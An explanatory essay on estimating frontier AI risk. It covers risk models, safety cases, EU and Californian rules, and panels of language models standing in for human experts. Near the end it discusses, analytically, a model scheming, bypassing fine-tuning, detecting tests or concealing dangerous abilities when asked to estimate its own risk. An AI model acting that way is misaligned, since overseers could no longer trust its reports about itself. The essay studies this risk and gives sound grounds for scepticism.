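This is a strong objection to putting a probability on extinction, or on any other catastrophe without precedent. It has less force against an estimate of ransomware damage, because ransomware attacks are common enough to provide a starting figure. The cyber scenarios still depend on judgement for the effect of AI, but that judgement adjusts a figure based on some data, and no such figure exists for an AI system escaping human control. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to the use of these forecasts in public policy, where a government has to justify costly restrictions to people who disagree. They accept that a company might find the forecasts useful.

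### Problems that more experts won't solve

The 22 experts at the workshop discussed the risk models themselves. Several researchers who developed the December 2025 method helped write the resulting paper, which means much of the criticism comes from people who want the method to succeed.

One problem is that the factors in a risk model may depend on each other. Five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. Most current risk models assume independence, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The December method captures some of this dependence by having experts estimate each step given the one before, and by taking all the values in a simulation run from the same expert. But it leaves out the likelihood that more criminals would join in if attacks succeeded more often.

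Most of the models also describe a single route of attack against fixed defences, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other within hours and change their methods from month to month. The cyber study left out any new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI, so its estimates could be too high.

Other gaps make the estimates too low. Combining the types of attacker, target and attack in the December paper gives 560 possibilities, but the cyber study modelled nine scenarios. The researchers also assigned no probability to attack routes missing from their diagrams. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current methods in effect produce a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can justify action, since a risk that is already too high in nine scenarios is too high overall, but a claim that a model is safe needs an upper bound.

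Finally, nobody can check these models against the catastrophes they are meant to prevent. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model, or checking whether its conclusion holds when the inputs change. They also recommend comparing several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but identify the same defence as preventing most of it, which is enough for choosing defences. But if every model leaves out the same scenario, agreement between their results doesn't make the estimated total any more accurate.

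### Should a safety case or a risk model come first?

Researchers also disagree about how these calculations relate to a safety case. An early proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), sketched a case whose objective is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the evidence is test results, outsiders' attempts to make it misbehave, expert consultation and forecasts of how its abilities might grow.

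Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but none of that evidence yields a figure like one in ten million. By the bound x + y − xy, an assessor would also need to be more than 99.99999% sure of the argument, unless something else limited the harm if it was wrong. The evidence could much more plausibly support a claim in words, such as that the model gives amateurs no more help than a search engine.

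Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise such cases from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. They object that developers finish a model, test it and then argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, such a decision could be to change the training so that the model learns less about biological weapons. A safety case should cover these decisions from the start of development until the model's retirement and rest on a systematic assessment of hazards.

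Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments themselves. In the cyber-misuse template that Barrett and colleagues used, evidence directly supports the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, with no argument to explain why the evidence is sufficient. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers borrow the name of the safety case but not its methods, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust them in AI.

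This seems right about what a good case should contain, but it doesn't supply the missing probability. Nobody can calculate how much a change in the training data reduces the chance of a biological attack, just as nobody can calculate how much each DO-178C objective reduces the failure rate of aircraft software. A case that covers the whole development process would give a reviewer more reasons for confidence and more places to look for defeaters, but most of those reasons would still be qualitative.

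Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also want to base safety cases on risk assessment. A safety case argues for a conclusion and need not cover every way harm could arise, so it can't replace a model of the risk scenarios, but that model's results should serve as evidence in the case. They found that the five industries they compared, including nuclear power and aviation, combine firm guarantees against some unacceptable events with probabilities for the rest. Current AI models are too opaque for most such guarantees, so their safety cases have to rely more on probabilities.

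The safety case then has to state what the risk model leaves out. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage per year, and an assessor is 80% confident that it covers the important scenarios and that its estimates are sound. If the assessor can't limit the risk in the other 20%, the chance could be as high as

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24

or 24%. Most of that comes from the doubt about the risk model, so looking for missing scenarios would help more than refining the 5%.

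### What the rules require and what developers write

According to Jackson and colleagues, developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must model how serious harm could arise and estimate the risk. The code lists four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. It calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't specify them, and researchers have not agreed on any. It accepts estimates in words as well as numbers, so a developer can comply without stating a probability.

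General standards don't fill the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models and address narrow-purpose systems.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The law sets no minimum probability for such harm. Developers' own safety frameworks mostly define their limits by what a model can do, and use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help it might give someone building a weapon.

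Developers have stated conclusions about risk in words too. In a 2025 pilot report, the AI company Anthropic assessed the risk that its models, acting on their own against people's intentions, could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It called the risk very low, but not completely negligible. One reader could take that to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million.

The choice of words also affects the companies that use these models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The firm would benefit from a safety case for the AI model that it could include in its own safety case, but developers don't currently provide one for this purpose. The firm can't use "very low"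 in a fault tree. A precise probability would be hard to defend, but the developer could give a band, such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 per year", and state the assumptions behind it. The firm's engineers could then use the band in their calculations and challenge it.

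## Can language models replace human experts in estimating risk?

Risk models for AI misuse need many judgements. For their ransomware scenario alone, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for 50 estimates each in each of two rounds. Collecting estimates this way takes weeks or months, and their nine scenarios together need thousands. Participants at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues also pointed out that few experts know both their own field and current AI.

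*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) notes that the NUREG-1150 study of nuclear accidents took several hundred experts and several years, and proposes giving the experts' work to language models. When Lorenz and Fritz had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 redo the ransomware estimates, it took eleven minutes and cost $11.

### How a panel of models works

Lorenz and Fritz use language models for every role in the Delphi method:

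1. An analyst writes a briefing that defines the quantity and sets out the evidence.
2. Five copies of one model receive the briefing, each with instructions to play a different expert. For cyberattacks, the roles include a network defender, a malware analyst and a compliance officer.
3. Each copy gives an estimate, a range and its reasons.
4. Another copy acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming who made them.
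5. Each panelist revises or confirms its estimate.
6. A program combines the final estimates, usually by taking their average or median.

An analyst can then change one piece of evidence and rerun everything, which is rarely practical with a human panel. Murray and colleagues used a simpler version with one round, because a second round did not noticeably improve the estimates. They had a cybersecurity expert check the results for implausible figures.

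### Fifty copies of a small model

Barrett and colleagues found that each part of a small safety argument would need 99.3% confidence, and they also looked for a repeatable way to estimate such confidences. They used a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in 40 roles such as economist and futurist. The copies revised their answers for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave the most weight to the copies whose answers had changed least.

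Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated on these questions, even though some of the human forecasts drew on six more months of news.

A panel can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 of the 100 events happened, a panel that answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would not help anyone decide which doubts about a safety case to investigate first, which is why Barrett and colleagues wanted the estimates.

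Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters of a cyber-misuse case. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%, including that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down and that cyber risks may outpace monitoring. The answers for each defeater had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points across ten runs, so most of the differences between the seven are about as small as the differences between runs. The 69% for "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" is also hard to interpret, because the statement is almost certainly true as worded. Barrett and colleagues call their confidence in the method preliminary and expect a mixed panel of people and models to do better.

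### Predicting a hidden score

Lorenz and Fritz tested how well newer models estimate known quantities, the scores of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one score, showed five panelists the other scores with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing one. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Scores to predict | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the other agents' average |
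|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without showing the models any other scores, the errors were about three to four times as large, so the models had not simply memorised the scores. The panels did rely on prior information about the agents, since their estimates became nearly useless once the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks.

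These results are good, but the kind of question was fairly easy. A panel that can see 19 of 20 scores mostly has to place the missing one among them, and the largest deviation on CyberGym came where the hidden agent had outscored all the others. An analyst estimating the probability of an unprecedented accident has no comparable scores to work from. Each panelist also answered only once, so the test provides no evidence that exchanging reasons helps.

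The panelists' ranges were much less reliable than their estimates. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and found worse overconfidence. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but letting a model reason for longer did not consistently help.

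Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the ranges. They used 30% of the questions to measure how far the true values lay from the estimates, relative to the width of the stated ranges, and rescaled the ranges for the other 70%. Most of the corrected ranges came close to the intended 95% coverage. This correction is easier with models than with people, because a model can answer thousands of test questions while a human expert typically answers about ten or twenty.

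Analysts can also use test questions to decide which models to weight more heavily. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's performance weights to groups of language models and reports the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable members. Both corrections assume that the models' errors on the test questions resemble their errors on the real question. Weighting human experts relies on the same disputed assumption.

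### Agreement with human panels

For quantities without known values, Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human experts. In an earlier study led by Malcolm Murray, two groups of cybersecurity experts had estimated how likely attackers would be to develop malware successfully with AI's help. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human group by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

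GPT-5.1 must then have differed from the other human group by at least 11.6 points. At least one of the human groups must also have been wrong by 8.3 points or more on average, and nobody knows which. Agreement with a human panel is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, but it does suggest that a model panel can sometimes replace a human one without adding much to the disagreement that already exists between human panels.

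The ransomware study gave a less favourable result. The models' probabilities were mostly close to those of the nine human experts, but their estimates of quantities without an upper limit were not. The table shows the median answers about an AI that could solve the hardest task considered.

| | Criminal groups | Attempts per group each year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
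| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The two model panels had the same briefing and roles, but their estimates implied numbers of attacks that differed by a factor of 19. A safety case that used either figure would depend heavily on which company's model the analyst happened to choose.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, both model panels gave a middle estimate of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the specialists. For 2300, the two model panels' middle estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Across the three studies, the models' estimates were close to the human experts' near known starting points and diverged on longer extrapolations. The human experts were also least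 certain about those longer extrapolations, so the comparison can't show whose estimates were wrong.

### A tie with professional forecasters

Forecasting competitions provide a harder test, because the answers become known. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team trailed by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scale in the second quarter of 2025, and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

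*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points between the team of professionals and the team of bots. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on its own benchmark. The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, has not found that language models match them in its own work, though it admits the sample is small. It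 also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had disappeared by 2026. Its better objection is that such questions are all short-term.

### Accidents that nobody may ever observe

Bot makers can learn which methods work from questions that resolve within months, and the bots can search for recent news. Neither advantage helps much in estimating the chance that two temperature sensors stick at the same time, since newspapers don't cover it and the plant's operators may never learn what the right probability was.

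Success on ordinary questions can also hide large errors about rare events. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 1% to events that really have a 0.1% chance loses, on average,

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008

per question. One who gives 40% to events with a 50% chance loses 0.01, over a hundred times as much. A bot could therefore do well on this score while overstating every one-in-a-thousand risk tenfold.

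Some risk estimates would be hard to check even with decades of data. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% at the lower figure and 86% at the higher one. Rejecting the higher figure with 95% confidence would take about 200 years without one.

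Human experts can't learn from such outcomes either, so this is no reason to prefer them in general. They have an advantage when they know something the briefing omits. An engineer who has worked at the plant may know that one technician calibrates both safety systems, while a model that reads only the design documents may estimate the two failure probabilities well but miss that the failures are linked. Lorenz and Fritz accept that accuracy depends on the briefing.

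### Repeatable answers and written reasons

Barrett and colleagues value model panels partly because they are reproducible and can be more transparent than human experts. Anyone with the same model, settings and briefing can repeat the procedure and should get a similar answer. But repeating the procedure will probably also repeat any error in how the model interprets the question.

This happened in the ransomware study, where the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The researchers wanted an estimate of the amount paid by victims who pay, but the wording could also mean the average over all successful attacks, which is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. In each model panel, four of the five panelists started from $165,000.

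Discussion made the error worse in the Claude panel. The one panelist that had read the question as intended lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after identifying it as an outlier. The corresponding panelist in the GPT panel kept its estimate and suggested that the others had included the chance of payment in theirs. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panelist's estimate for the weakest AI was within 6% of $550,000.

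Lorenz and Fritz present this as an advantage of the method, and it is one, since they could find the ambiguity and rerun the panels without reconvening anyone. However, the models' answers stood out because a human panel had answered the same question. An analyst who had replaced the human experts would not have had that warning. The Claude panelists' written reasons did not mention the $165,000 either, which appeared only in the longer records of their reasoning.

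Written reasons may explain little about an estimate even when nobody has misread the question. Both model panels mentioned limits on the number of criminal groups, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, yet one estimated 27 groups and the other 175. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model sort 1,862 written reasons, from people and models, by kind of argument. The kinds of argument explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates. The human experts were not very transparent either, as they wrote much shorter reasons and left 13% of the fields blank.

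Five copies of one model are also not five independent experts. On the ransomware questions, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before the exchange of reasons and by 0.5 afterwards. The same role on different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. If the errors of n panelists all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

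n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent panelists. With a correlation of 0.8, five panelists are worth about 1.19 independent ones, and fifty are worth 1.24. Nobody has measured the correlation for accident risks, but if it is high, enlarging the panel achieves almost nothing. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first estimates and by the disagreement between different models, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow.

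### When a model assesses its own kind

In a safety case for an AI model, a language model used to estimate risk may have the same design, similar training data and the same blind spots as the system under assessment. This overlap doesn't arise when a language model estimates how often a pump fails. Jackson and colleagues call the problem "epistemic circularity". They add that a model's ability to detect a test could also bias its estimates.

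Barrett and colleagues' panel assigned only 19% to the defeater that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, far below its figures for the other seven. That estimate may have been sensible, since the other defeaters concerned familiar failings of companies, tests and attackers. But if a model did conceal dangerous abilities, its own estimate of that risk would be worthless. Asking another company's model would help only if that model did not conceal them too.

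Human experts are too scarce to supply every number, so Jackson and colleagues don't rule out models' estimates. They want these estimates to be rigorously validated and combined with human oversight. They also expect policymakers to be more sceptical of a model's estimate than of a human expert's, even where the model forecasts as well or better. That scepticism seems justified when the question is whether the model itself is scheming, because good forecasts on other subjects would not show that its answer about itself was honest.
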